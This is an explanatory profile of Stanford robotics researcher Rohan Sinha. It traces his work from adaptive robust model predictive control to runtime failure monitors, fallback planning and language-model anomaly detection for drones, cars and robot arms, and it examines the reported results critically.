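# Rohan Sinha's career from robust control to runtime monitoring of robots

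## Education, the Stanford lab and career to 2026

Rohan Sinha is a robotics researcher at Stanford University who works on keeping robots safe when their machine-learned components become unreliable. Self-driving cars and drones use neural networks to interpret camera images, and these networks can make serious errors without any outward sign when a scene is unlike those in their training data. Sinha's papers present methods for detecting this while the robot is running and bringing it to safety. More recent papers present methods for tracing a failure to the training data behind it. His earliest papers are purely about control engineering, which involves computing commands that keep a machine stable and within its limits.

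### Education and positions

Sinha earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and mechanical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, with honors and a distinction in general scholarship. According to the biography in *Student Speakers*, Stanford University's announcement of a seminar talk on 15 May 2026, Sinha also did undergraduate research with Francesco Borrelli in the Model Predictive Control Lab and with Benjamin Recht, who works on machine learning, in the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab. It seems fairly safe to connect this pairing to Sinha's later career, because a robot that has to cope with its own faulty perception needs a learned model to recognise the trouble and a controller that can still respond.

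Searches for papers from Sinha's Berkeley years also turn up a namesake's work. A bibliographic database's page, *Rohan Sinha*, attributes 23 papers from 2014 to 2025 to one author, but eight concern flash memories, charge pumps and other chip circuitry and are evidently someone else's. The earliest robotics papers on the page date from 2022.

Stanford admitted Sinha as a master's student in aeronautics and astronautics in autumn 2020 and as a PhD student in the same department in summer 2022, according to the university's student profile, *Rohan Sinha*. Sinha's first known paper with Marco Pavone, who became the doctoral adviser, is from April 2021, more than a year before the PhD began, and deals with controlling a robot whose dynamics are partly unknown. Sinha was also a student researcher at Google DeepMind Robotics at some point before May 2026.

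On 15 May 2026 Sinha, still a PhD candidate, gave a talk on how to detect, avoid and learn from robot failures, which is close to a summary of Sinha's whole body of work. The degree was probably near its end, since Stanford University's *Mac Schwager*, the profile of another robotics professor in the department, lists Schwager as a reader of Sinha's dissertation and an examiner at the oral defence. The talk is the last dated record of Sinha's position, and no dissertation or later post has been found.

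### Pavone's lab and the main collaborators

Sinha did nearly all of this work at Stanford's Autonomous Systems Laboratory, which Marco Pavone directs. Pavone's Stanford profile lists his main interests as the analysis, design and control of autonomous systems, especially self-driving cars, autonomous aerospace vehicles and future mobility systems. He also leads autonomous-vehicle research at the chipmaker NVIDIA and previously worked in the robotics section of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The lab's publications range from congestion pricing to spacecraft trajectories. They include work on ReachBot, a robot designed to pull itself through lava tubes on the Moon or Mars with extendable booms. The team tested a single arm in a lava tube in the Mojave Desert. Sinha's entry in the lab's member list reads "Trustworthy autonomy and out-of-distribution generalization".

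Sinha's collaborators changed as his research subject did. James Harrison and Spencer Richards, both then in Pavone's group, co-wrote the 2021 control paper. Richards also co-wrote *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), in which Sinha turned from uncertain dynamics to unreliable learned components. Edward Schmerling, an alumnus of the lab, co-wrote that paper and the two main papers on language models that followed, by which time he was at NVIDIA.

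Amine Elhafsi, a doctoral student working on safe robot navigation, was Sinha's closest collaborator on those language-model papers. According to the Autonomous Systems Laboratory's publication records, Elhafsi was first author and Sinha second on a 2023 paper about semantic anomalies, which are scenes of ordinary objects whose combination misleads the robot, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The order was reversed on *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), which makes this kind of monitoring fast enough for a moving robot.

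Matthew Foutter, a mechanical engineering student and co-author of the 2024 paper, led a separate project for space robots, with Sinha as third author. Foutter's team turned an existing collection of Mars terrain images into questions and answers, then used them to train a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. Off-the-shelf models reasoned poorly about the Martian surface. Training on a few thousand examples significantly improved the answers, according to the abstract of the project's paper.

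Christopher Agia has the largest part in the most recent work. Agia, a computer science student whom Pavone advised jointly with the roboticist Jeannette Bohg, is first author of two papers on robot arms and other manipulators, with Sinha second. Sentinel detects failures as they develop, and CUPID sorts training data. Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, but Agia (2026) also claims, in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, to have led or jointly led every aspect of both projects, from conception to writing. Agia thanks Sinha and Jingyun Yang for "the many long nights" they put into the shared research. Both papers are therefore part of Sinha's work, but they are less Sinha's own than the 2024 paper is.

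Much of Sinha's published work after 2024 also has someone else as first author. Sinha's ML Anthology page lists five papers from 2024 and 2025 at two robot-learning and control conferences. Sinha is second author on four of them and third on the other, and the first authors are Agia, Milan Ganai, Jacky Kwok and Emi Soroka. This is probably not a retreat, since senior doctoral students often take these positions on younger colleagues' projects, but the available record doesn't show how the work was divided.

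### Awards

Sinha's work has won two prizes, both connected with Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), a leading robotics conference. At the 2024 conference in Delft, Sinha and his colleagues won an outstanding paper award for their paper on using language models to spot unusual hazards in time for the robot to react.

The second prize is a best paper award from a 2025 RSS workshop, which Sinha's biography calls RoboEval. The Interactive Perception and Robot Learning Lab, Agia's other research group at Stanford, announced that CUPID had won the prize at the RSS 2025 "Workshop on Robot Evaluation". The two names almost certainly refer to the same event. The proposal page, *1st Workshop on Evaluating Robots for the Real World* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2025), uses the short name RoboEval. The page of the workshop as held, *Robot Evaluation for the Real World* (Robotics: Science and Systems,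 2025), has the same date and city (25 June, Los Angeles) and several of the same people. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating how much each human demonstration in a robot's training data helped or harmed its performance. A workshop prize carries less weight than a conference one, and Agia led the project, so the 2024 award is stronger evidence of Sinha's own standing.

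### The basic concepts, on a delivery drone

A drone that delivers parcels to gardens might use a neural network to estimate from camera images where there is clear, level ground, and a controller to fly there. Even if engineers trained the network on many thousands of pictures of gardens, it could mistake a swimming pool's taut green cover for lawn if no training picture contained one.

That image is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which means it is unlike the data a learned model was trained on, and the model may fail on it unpredictably. Not every OOD input causes a failure. A garden full of plastic flamingos is also unlike the training pictures, but the drone might land in it without difficulty. Agia points out that even a shift too small for a person to notice can push a robot outside the range where its training supports it. Errors can also accumulate. A slightly wrong estimate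 moves the drone to a slightly unusual position, which makes the next image more unusual, so a check on single images can miss a failure that develops over several seconds. This is one reason Sinha and colleagues took a "system-level" view in 2022, connecting machine-learning research on models in isolation to the problems of a whole robot.

Collecting more pictures would help with pools, but this research assumes that it would never help with everything. Agia argues that real environments vary in such open-ended ways that every deployed robot will eventually meet a situation it handles badly, however large its training set. He cites self-driving cars as a field where reliability in rare situations came from many safety mechanisms working together. I find it hard to dispute that some such inputs will always remain, but the value of the work described below depends on how often they occur.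 A safeguard is worth far more weight and battery if it protects against an event that happens on one flight in a hundred than on one in ten million.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a robot while it operates and raises an alarm when the robot may be unreliable. Agia gives a precise version for a robot's policy, meaning the rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into actions. At each moment *t* the monitor receives the history so far,

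τₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ),

where each *s* is a state of the robot and its surroundings and each *a* an action. It returns either "ok" or "failure", as a prediction of whether the policy will fail at its task if it carries on. Many monitors compute a score and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Agia sets such thresholds using a small collection of successful runs, which is convenient, because it means nobody has to crash any drones first.

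Two error rates describe how well a monitor performs. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that raise none. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 flights would end badly, and that the monitor catches 18 of them but also stops 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The false negative rate is then 10% and the false positive rate 5%, but 49 of the 67 alarms, nearly three in four, are false. When failures are rare, even a good monitor interrupts many harmless deliveries. Lowering the threshold to catch the last two dangerous flights would interrupt more. Timing also matters, because an alarm half a second before the drone touches the pool cover is of little use.

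The drone's controller, in this example, uses model predictive control (MPC): it repeatedly plans a short trajectory under constraints, applies the first input and plans again. Write *x* for the drone's state (its position, velocity and tilt) and *u* for the commands to its motors. At each step the controller looks for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ that makes some cost as small as possible, perhaps a mixture of distance to the garden and energy used. The sequence has to satisfy two kinds of condition:

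- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) for every step *k*, where *f* is a model of how the drone moves;
- every state and command stays within set limits, such as a minimum distance from roofs and a maximum tilt.

The controller sends only u₀ to the motors. A fraction of a second later, it measures where the drone is and solves the whole problem again from there. If a gust has pushed the drone sideways, the new plan starts from the new position. This constant replanning helps MPC cope with disturbances, and its explicit limits make it attractive for safety.

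The controller can go wrong in two obvious ways. The model *f* may be inaccurate, for example because the parcel is heavier than expected, and then the drone will not follow the optimised trajectory. The limits may also be based on bad information. If the network has labelled a pool cover as lawn, the controller will plan a route to the pool.

Suppose the runtime monitor raises an alarm. The drone cannot just stop, as a car might pull over. It has perhaps ninety seconds of battery left, and the nearest open field may be two minutes behind it. It needs a fallback plan, a trajectory prepared in advance that takes the robot to safety when normal operation must stop. Preparing the plan in advance is most of the difficulty, because a controller designed only to complete the delivery may fly the drone past the last point from which it can reach the field. To prevent that, the controller must check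 before each move that some route to safety will still exist afterwards, and must sometimes accept a slower delivery.

Sinha and colleagues tested their controller on a real quadrotor, which had to land on a red box while ignoring harmless clutter, and could fall back on landing on a blue box or hovering in a holding zone. In simulation, they compared the controller with an ordinary MPC that started looking for a fallback only after a language model had produced its output. By then, there was no guarantee that any fallback was still feasible.

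## From uncertain dynamics to failing perception

Between 2021 and 2023, Sinha's research moved from robots with partly unknown dynamics to robots whose position estimates may be badly wrong. In the earlier problem, a drone's controller might have an accurate position but be unable to predict the force of the wind. In the later one, a neural network estimates the position and can fail in rain or at night, and the controller can't correct that error by adding thrust.

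### Adaptive robust MPC

Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control with Matched and Unmatched Uncertainty*, considered robots that obey

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + f(x(t)) + v(t).

Here *x* and *u* are as before, *A* and *B* are known matrices, and *v* is random noise within known limits. The function *f* now covers only the unknown part of the motion, such as the effect of wind that varies from place to place. The method assumes that *f* is a weighted sum of known functions, f(x) = Wφ(x), so the controller only has to learn the weights *W* from the robot's movements.

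The usual approach was to work out the range of pushes that *f* could produce anywhere, then plan as though any of them might come at any moment. Francesco Borrelli, whose Berkeley lab Sinha had worked in, co-wrote several of the papers that do this. The approach is safe but wasteful, because a controller that has learned where a downdraught is could add thrust there instead. A controller that plans only for the worst case gains little from learning, since knowing the downdraught more precisely doesn't make it weaker.

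Sinha and colleagues split *f* in two. A matched uncertainty always lies in the range of *B*, which means that some command would have exactly the same effect on the state, and the opposite command cancels it. An unmatched uncertainty has, in at least some states, a component that no command can reproduce. A quadrotor can offset a downdraught at once by raising its thrust, but it has to tilt before it can resist a sideways gust. The control law is

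u = u* − B†f̂(x),

where f̂ is the current estimate of *f*, and B† (the pseudoinverse of *B*) picks out the command whose effect comes closest to f̂. Putting this into the first equation leaves a disturbance of

d = v + BB†(f − f̂) + (I − BB†)f.

The term with f − f̂ is the estimation error in the part the motors can cancel, which shrinks as the estimates improve. The term with I − BB† is the unmatched part, which remains at full size. The controller then uses robust MPC to choose u* so that the robot stays within its limits for every sequence of *d* that the current error bounds allow.

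The simplest example in the paper has two states, a position *p* and a velocity *s*:

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.2 s(t) + f₁

s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t) + f₂

plus noise. The command acts directly on velocity alone, so it can cancel f₂ but not f₁. In one test f₁ was zero and f₂ was 0.5 tanh(s), a push that grows with speed and levels off at 0.5. Suppose the controller has estimated the 0.5 as 0.45. It subtracts 0.45 tanh(s) from its command, and the remaining push never exceeds 0.05, a tenth of the original. This has a price, because the command had to stay between −2 and 2, and the cancellation can use up nearly a quarter of the available effort. Another test added an f₁ of up to 0.14 per step, for which the controller had to leave room.

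In the matched test, the new controller tolerated disturbances more than twice as large as the worst-case benchmark could. Its control cost was about the same as the benchmark's wherever both worked, so it helps mainly in conditions where the benchmark finds no safe plan. When part of the disturbance was unmatched, the new controller again tolerated about twice as much, but this advantage shrank as the unmatched share grew. Sinha and his coauthors built the benchmark because they knew of no existing worst-case controller for this kind of uncertainty.

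They also simulated a quadrotor in wind. The benchmark could not guarantee safety for any of these flights, so they compared their adaptive controller with an MPC that ignored the wind. With wind from straight above, the adaptive controller reached its target quickly, while the other drifted well away. With wind at 22.5 degrees, the adaptive controller settled slightly to one side of the target because it could cancel only the vertical part of the wind.

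In December 2022, Sinha, Harrison and colleagues published an extended version, *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, in which they added a way to learn the functions φ in advance from flights in many different winds. The simulated drone then adapted to a new wind within a single flight. They also tried cruise control on a hilly road. Ride quality was about 30% better than with the benchmark, though partly because their car accelerated more gently at the start.

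The method assumes that the controller has an exact measurement of the state. If the drone is five metres from its estimated position, the controller will cancel the wind at the wrong spot and miscalculate the drone's distance from the roofs. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that exact measurement is often impossible in practice, and called the extension to imperfect measurements "a highly complex and largely open problem".

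### The system-level view of unfamiliar data

In a paper from the same month, Sinha and colleagues argue for a system-level view, in which roboticists judge OOD data by its effect on the whole robot. Machine-learning researchers commonly measure how much accuracy a model loses on a set of independent OOD examples. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away will probably be fine, but the same error with a nearby tree could cause a crash. An occasional missed detection may also be tolerable, but not a long run of them, which a camera network might produce at night.

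A robot can perform badly for its users even when every object it encounters is familiar. Suppose engineers train a household robot on ten tasks to maximise its average score. It may become good at loading dishwashers but poor at sweeping. A family that mostly wants the floor swept will then have a bad robot, despite its excellent average in the lab.

The paper sets six research tasks, two for each of three timescales:

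- While the robot is acting, predict from all its sensors that it is about to fail, and design the controller so that it can respond to such a warning.
- Over a whole run, allow for errors that persist from one moment to the next, and steer the robot away from conditions its models handle badly.
- Over repeated deployments, use the data from operation to improve the models, and choose which data are worth storing and labelling.

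This is a position paper, with no algorithm or experiment. Its main argument is hard to fault, but accepting it makes a monitor much harder to build, because an image's unfamiliarity depends only on the image and the training data, while the danger also depends on the drone's speed, what is nearby and what the controller will do next. The paper also acknowledges that provable safety is virtually unattainable in the open world without restrictive assumptions, so any later guarantee holds only if its assumptions do.

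### Detecting gradual shift between runs

Some changes are slow enough to detect between runs, such as a camera getting dirtier each day or evening falling over an airport while aircraft continue to taxi. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor for such changes. After each run, a small neural network receives one image from that run and one from an earlier collection, in random order, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance.

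The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average to 1, so under pure guessing the expected score never changes. Such a sequence is called a martingale, and Doob's inequality, a standard result, implies that the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The monitor raises an alert at 100, which takes thirteen correct guesses in a row or a longer sequence with some wrong ones. The network also trains on each new image after its guess, so it can learn to recognise a change that was absent from the original data.

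Luo and colleagues tested the monitor in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator, on an aircraft that steered along a runway by camera as day turned to night. The monitor raised an alert after an average of 14.45 evening runs, compared with 161.18 for an earlier martingale method. It detected the change in all 100 trials, while the earlier method missed it in 34. When the earlier method was given features from a pretrained neural network, its average fell to 37.44 runs. In 300 trials with no change, the new monitor raised two false alerts, within its 1% limit.

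They also had a real robot, floating on a nearly frictionless table, practise docking with a target. After each attempt, they stuck another white strip over the target to imitate paint chipping off a space station's docking port. The alert came at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither version of the earlier method gave a warning before the failure. This was apparently a single sequence of attempts, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its reliability.

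The 1% limit applies only when nothing has changed. A harmless change, such as new paint on the hangars, might also set off an alert, which is awkward for a group that wants to judge OOD data by its effect on the robot. Luo and colleagues reasonably argue that a monitor that waits for performance to drop may be too late, because a bolt can work loose for weeks while the machine runs perfectly, then fall out. They also say their method cannot handle a sudden event in the middle of a run, because one strange image is not enough evidence that conditions have changed.

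Sinha addressed sudden failures in a tutorial on 20 July 2023. According to Stanford's *Avoiding failures in ML-enabled systems* (2023), the tutorial covered how to detect when an autonomous system is outside the conditions it can handle, and how to move it safely to a "minimal risk condition".

### Fallback-Safe MPC

Two months after the tutorial, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presented a full method for doing this. It dropped the assumption that the controller has access to the true state. Instead, a neural network estimates the state from camera images, and the estimate may be wrong by any amount at any moment. A few simpler sensors remain reliable, but they cannot replace the camera. In one of the paper's examples, a drone that loses its vision can still measure its tilt and speed but not its position.

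The engineer first chooses a set of acceptable perception errors, for example up to 5 cm in each direction. The network's estimate x̂ of the true state x counts as reliable while the error x − x̂ stays inside this set, and any error outside it is a perception fault. A larger set makes the controller more cautious all the time, because it must always allow for errors of that size, while a smaller set makes it abandon the task more often.

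The engineer also specifies a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe once it arrives. There must be a recovery policy that keeps the robot inside this set using only the reliable sensors, despite any disturbance within known limits. A drone that has landed in a field and switched off its motors meets this condition because it no longer needs to locate the trees.

At every step the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan uses only the reliable sensors and lasts T + 1 steps. Let R_k be the set of all states the robot might be in after *k* steps of the fallback plan, given any tolerable perception error now and any disturbance on the way. The plans must meet these conditions:

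- R_k lies within the safety limits for every *k* from 0 to *T*, and the fallback commands stay within the motors' limits;
- R_(T+1) lies inside the recovery set;
- the normal plan and the fallback plan begin with the same command.

The scheme depends on the shared first command because the controller has to act before the next image arrives, and that image may be unusable. If the image sets off the alarm, the robot has already taken the first step of a valid fallback plan and continues with it. If there is no alarm, the controller plans again. It can always find a valid plan, because the rest of the old fallback plan, with the recovery policy added at the end, still meets the conditions. So if the controller can find a plan at the start, and the alarm goes off no later than the first fault, the robot stays within its limits throughout.

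Sinha and colleagues tested this in two simulations of a quadrotor, both with a perfect alarm to isolate the planning. In the first, the drone's vision failed while it was landing. Their controller aborted the landing and flew up into open space, while an ordinary robust MPC, which relied on the position estimates, crashed. In the second, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. Under their controller, it approached slowly, kept a landing place on the near side within reach, and crossed only once it had found a fallback plan that ended on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the fault occurred, landed on the road.

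### Calibrating the alarm

A real alarm is imperfect. In the aircraft test described below, the alarm used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder was trained only on images from clear mornings, so it reconstructs snow badly, and a large reconstruction error is a sign of trouble. Someone still has to choose how large an error triggers the alarm.

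The 2023 paper does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns almost any score into a decision with a known error rate, provided that past and future cases come from the same distribution. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) had already used it to tune warning systems for drivers and for robot grasping, guaranteeing a false negative rate of ε with as few as 1/ε data points. That method handles one decision at a time, whereas a taxiing aircraft produces a long series of very similar images. The 2023 paper avoids this problem by considering only the first fault in each run. An alarm at or before that moment is enough for safety, and the first faults of separate runs are independent even though successive images are not.

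The engineer records a number of runs with the true state known, and notes the anomaly score at the first fault in each run that has one. Call this collection of scores *A*, with |A| members. During operation, the monitor compares each new score with the collection and raises the alarm unless too many of the recorded fault scores are higher. With a risk setting δ, the resulting guarantee is

Prob(all limits hold for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV(P, P′).

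TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *P* describes the first faults in the calibration runs, and *P′* describes the first faults in deployment that the monitor has not pre-empted with an alarm. TV is zero if the environment stays the same and the engineer collects the calibration runs with the same controller and a perfect alarm. Otherwise it could be anything up to 1, and according to the paper it cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions.

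If the engineer wants a total risk of at most 10% and TV is zero, δ has to be 0.10 − 1/(|A| + 1), which is positive only if |A| is more than 9. With nine recorded faults, δ is zero and the monitor raises the alarm at every step. With ten, it raises the alarm as soon as the score exceeds the lowest of the ten faults' scores. A new fault has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below them all, about 9%, which is just within the tolerance. By the same arithmetic, a 5% tolerance requires more than 19 recorded faults, and 0.1% requires more than 999. The minimum of 1/(|A| + 1) comes from conformal prediction itself. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the same minimum miss rate, 1/(N + 1), for a warning system calibrated on *N* unsafe examples.

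These numbers are small compared with what it takes to train a vision network, and they don't depend on the network's size, which is the method's main attraction. The guarantee is also cautious in one respect, because the proof treats a fault as certain. If only one run in three has a fault, a 10% miss rate means at most about 3% of runs are in danger. But the miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so an engineer who happens to record ten unusually obvious faults will get a worse monitor than the formula suggests.

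### The aircraft-taxiing test

The main test used an aircraft in X-Plane 11 that had to stay within 6 metres of a runway's centreline. Sinha and colleagues trained its vision network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. Two thirds of the test runs stayed clear, and in the others darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise began to reduce visibility after 13 to 19 seconds. An estimate counted as faulty if it was off by more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

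They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The false negative rate stayed within its bound at every risk tolerance they tried. The monitor raised almost no alarms in runs without a perception fault, even at tolerances as low as 5%. At a 10% tolerance, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

So up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. This is compatible with the near-zero false positive rate, because the paper counts an alarm as false only if the perception was sound. In most of the unnecessary stops, the network was probably wrong about the aircraft's position, but not in a way that would have taken it off the runway. The monitor therefore falls short of the 2022 paper's standard, because it detects errors in one component rather than danger to the whole system. The paper on the monitor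 lists this as a problem for future work.

The test and calibration runs also came from the same mixture of weather, which makes TV zero by design. This is a fair check of the mathematics, and the result is good, but it provides no evidence about weather missing from the calibration runs.

The method's most serious limit is that somebody has to collect examples of the faults beforehand. The intended use is something like taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe, where it is reasonable to ask for a few trial runs. But much of the worry about OOD inputs concerns those nobody thought of. The autoencoder might well react to a pool cover that looks like lawn, since it gives high scores to many unfamiliar images, but the 10% figure would no longer apply.

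The robot also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, because the statistical argument covers only the time up to the first fault. A delivery drone that lands because of glare, for example, cannot then finish its delivery. AESOP, the controller in Sinha's 2024 paper on language models, lets the robot resume its task after a false alarm.

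## Language models that watch for unusual hazards

The alarm in Fallback-Safe MPC reacts to a bad position estimate, but a robot can also get into danger when its vision system has made no obvious mistake. Tesla's driving software has disengaged because of unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and Teslas have braked dangerously for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. In both cases the software recognised the object correctly but went wrong because it didn't account for where the object was.

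*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a large language model can catch such semantic anomalies. A monitor that checks each component separately tends to miss them because no component has clearly failed. A person would usually see the problem at once, and a large language model might too, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing.

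### The 2023 monitor

Twice a second, an object detector lists the objects in the camera image with a little context, such as "a cyclist on the sidewalk". The monitor puts this list in a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. The prompt contains four questions about each object: is it common, can it influence the car, can the car drive safely near it, and could it cause an unsafe manoeuvre? The model writes out its answers before classifying the whole scene as normal or anomalous, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt also includes a worked example, in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

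Elhafsi started the project and developed the method, while Sinha built the framework for the simulated car's software and worked on the driving experiments. The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, and included stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. The monitor detected 46 of the 50 anomalies (92%), but it also raised an alarm on 22% of normal observations. On ordinary drives past working traffic lights, the false alarm rate was 46%. Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With corrected descriptions, the monitor detected all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

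Two conventional OOD detectors caught only 30% and 48% of the anomalies. One of them, SCOD, measures how uncertain the vision network is. SCOD caught 80% of the vision network's own mistakes, while the language model caught only 9%, with similarly high false alarm rates. A robot would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

The 92% is generous because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, whereas false alarms were counted one observation at a time. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues used the same simulated scenes but scored every frame separately. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, flagged 33% of the anomalous frames and 3% of the normal ones. It flagged only 12% of the anomalous frames with stop signs on billboards.

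These results may be less contradictory than they look. If an anomaly is in view for ten frames, and a monitor has an independent one-in-three chance of flagging each, it will flag at least one of them 98% of the time. But real frames are far from independent, and an alarm on the tenth frame may come too late to brake, so the per-frame figure is probably the better guide for a car that has to react within a second or two. Elhafsi, Foutter and Pavone co-wrote the retest, so it isn't fully independent.

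Elhafsi and colleagues also tried the monitor on a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. They added either a neutral object to the table or one that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the neutral objects, which agreed fairly well with human judgement.

The monitor did not help predict whether the arm would fail. With a confusing object on the table, it raised an alarm in 113 of the 136 failed attempts (83%), but also in 103 of the 114 successful ones (90%). The arm's policy failed about 30% of the time even with nothing extra on the table, often by reaching for empty space. A monitor that only looks for sensible reasons to fail can't predict such failures. Sentinel, which Agia and Sinha developed later, monitors the policy's behaviour instead.

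### How AESOP notices something new

A language model that takes several seconds to answer is little help to a drone that is about to land. AESOP, the method in the 2024 paper that won the RSS award, therefore uses a fast detector to flag unusual scenes and a slower language model to assess whether they are dangerous. The name refers to the fable of the tortoise and the hare.

The fast detector relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text or image, so that similar meanings lie close together. Before deployment, the engineer collects scenes that the robot has handled well and stores an embedding eᵢ of each. During operation, the detector computes the embedding *e* of the current scene and gives it the score

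s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A scene that exactly matches a stored one scores −1, and the score rises as the closest match gets worse. Most of the experiments used the five closest matches.

To set the alarm threshold, the engineer scores every stored scene against all the others and takes a high quantile of the scores, usually the 95th percentile, so 950 of 1,000 stored scenes would score at or below it. Unlike the 2023 alarm, this method has no guaranteed error rate, but it needs no recorded faults, which removes the earlier method's most serious limit, at least in principle.

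Sinha and colleagues first tested the detector on text alone. The hardest test used 18,400 short descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter. The detector classified 93% of them correctly using MPNet, a small embedding model with 110 million parameters. GPT-4 managed 75% when it answered immediately and 86% with chain-of-thought prompting. A small model with the right examples can therefore do this job well, though the comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat uneven. An anomaly in this test meant something outside the taxi's normal experience, and only the embedding detector had a record of that experience. Sinha and colleagues reasonably argue that such a record would not have fitted into a prompt.

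The stored examples have to be the right ones, though. In a further test on the CARLA driving scenes, CLIP, an OpenAI model that can embed images directly, detected 86% of anomalous scenes with 5% false alarms when the stored images included normal drives along the same routes. False alarms rose to 57% when the team removed from the store every route on which an anomaly ever appeared, so that the car was in effect driving down new streets.

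This happened because a CLIP embedding mixes what a scene means with what it looks like. An unfamiliar row of buildings moves the embedding away from every stored image, even if the street is ordinary. The threshold came from familiar streets, so it is too low for new ones. CLIP's detection rate also rose, to 99%, but this is expected of a detector that raises the alarm most of the time.

A text description leaves out most of this visual detail, since "a car on the road" reads the same on any street. With text embeddings from Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, false alarms rose only from 5% to 19%. That is still nearly four times as many, although the paper describes text detectors as unaffected by visual appearance. The text results also depended on correcting the object detector's output. Without corrections, the best average accuracy was 70%. The figures for unfamiliar routes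 matter most for a delivery drone that visits new gardens every day.

### Keeping several escape routes open

An alarm from the fast detector means only that the scene is new. AESOP then sends a description of the scene to the slower language model, which chooses between carrying on and going to one of several recovery sets, such as a field or a car park. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting caught 89% of dangerous anomalies and raised false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the same kind of prompting, caught 82% with 28% false alarms. The smallest model tested, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, did little better than chance. The models only had to decide whether a fallback was necessary, so these figures don't measure how often they would choose the right one.

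The drone keeps moving while the language model produces its answer. At every time step, the controller computes a normal plan and a recovery plan for each available recovery set. As in Fallback-Safe MPC, all the plans respect the drone's limits and begin with the same command, and each recovery plan ends inside its own recovery set. AESOP also requires the recovery plans to share all their commands until the longest expected wait for an answer is over, so that the drone can begin to retreat before a recovery set has been chosen. After an alarm, the controller shortens both the remaining wait and the remaining plan by one step at a time, which keeps all the recovery sets that were available at the alarm within reach. In practice the drone usually slows down, then speeds up again and continues its delivery if the language model judges the scene harmless.

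The paper proves that if the controller can find such plans at the start, the drone always stays within its limits and can always reach at least one recovery set. If the language model chooses a recovery set, the drone reaches it within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

The theorem guarantees that the drone will reach the chosen site on time, but not that the choice is right. The language model could pick a field full of people. The proof assumes that the answer comes within *K* steps, that the controller has the drone's exact state, and that its model of the drone's motion is perfect. Sinha's earlier papers allowed for wind or faulty position estimates. AESOP's theorem allows for neither, which makes it mathematically weaker, although the paper is about a different problem.

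In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP always reached the recovery set that the language model had chosen. A version of Fallback-Safe MPC did so in 23% of flights, and a naive planner that prepared no fallback did so in 15%. AESOP's result mostly confirms the theorem, since the simulation met its assumptions, and the paper describes the result as "by design". The 23% does not measure the performance of the original Fallback-Safe MPC, which starts its fallback as soon as the alarm goes off. The version tested here continued the delivery until the language model had answered, by which time the chosen landing place was often out of reach. The test therefore measures the benefit of planning for the wait, and that benefit was evidently large.

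### Whether the answer comes in time

On the small computer the team used for a real drone, the object detector took 0.025 seconds and MPNet took 0.028, so the fast detector could check about 19 scenes a second. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, which ran on remote servers, took 18.9 seconds on average.

The simulated flights allowed the language model 1.5 seconds within a 4-second plan, a figure based on another group's experience with shorter, conversational GPT-4 queries. GPT-4, the most accurate reasoner in the study, would have needed more than twelve times that long, or nearly five times the length of the whole plan. In one demonstration the drone flew at about 2.5 metres per second, so it would travel under 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 47 metres in the time GPT-4 took. The paper reports a 100% recovery rate and an 89% detection rate, but no single system in it achieved both.

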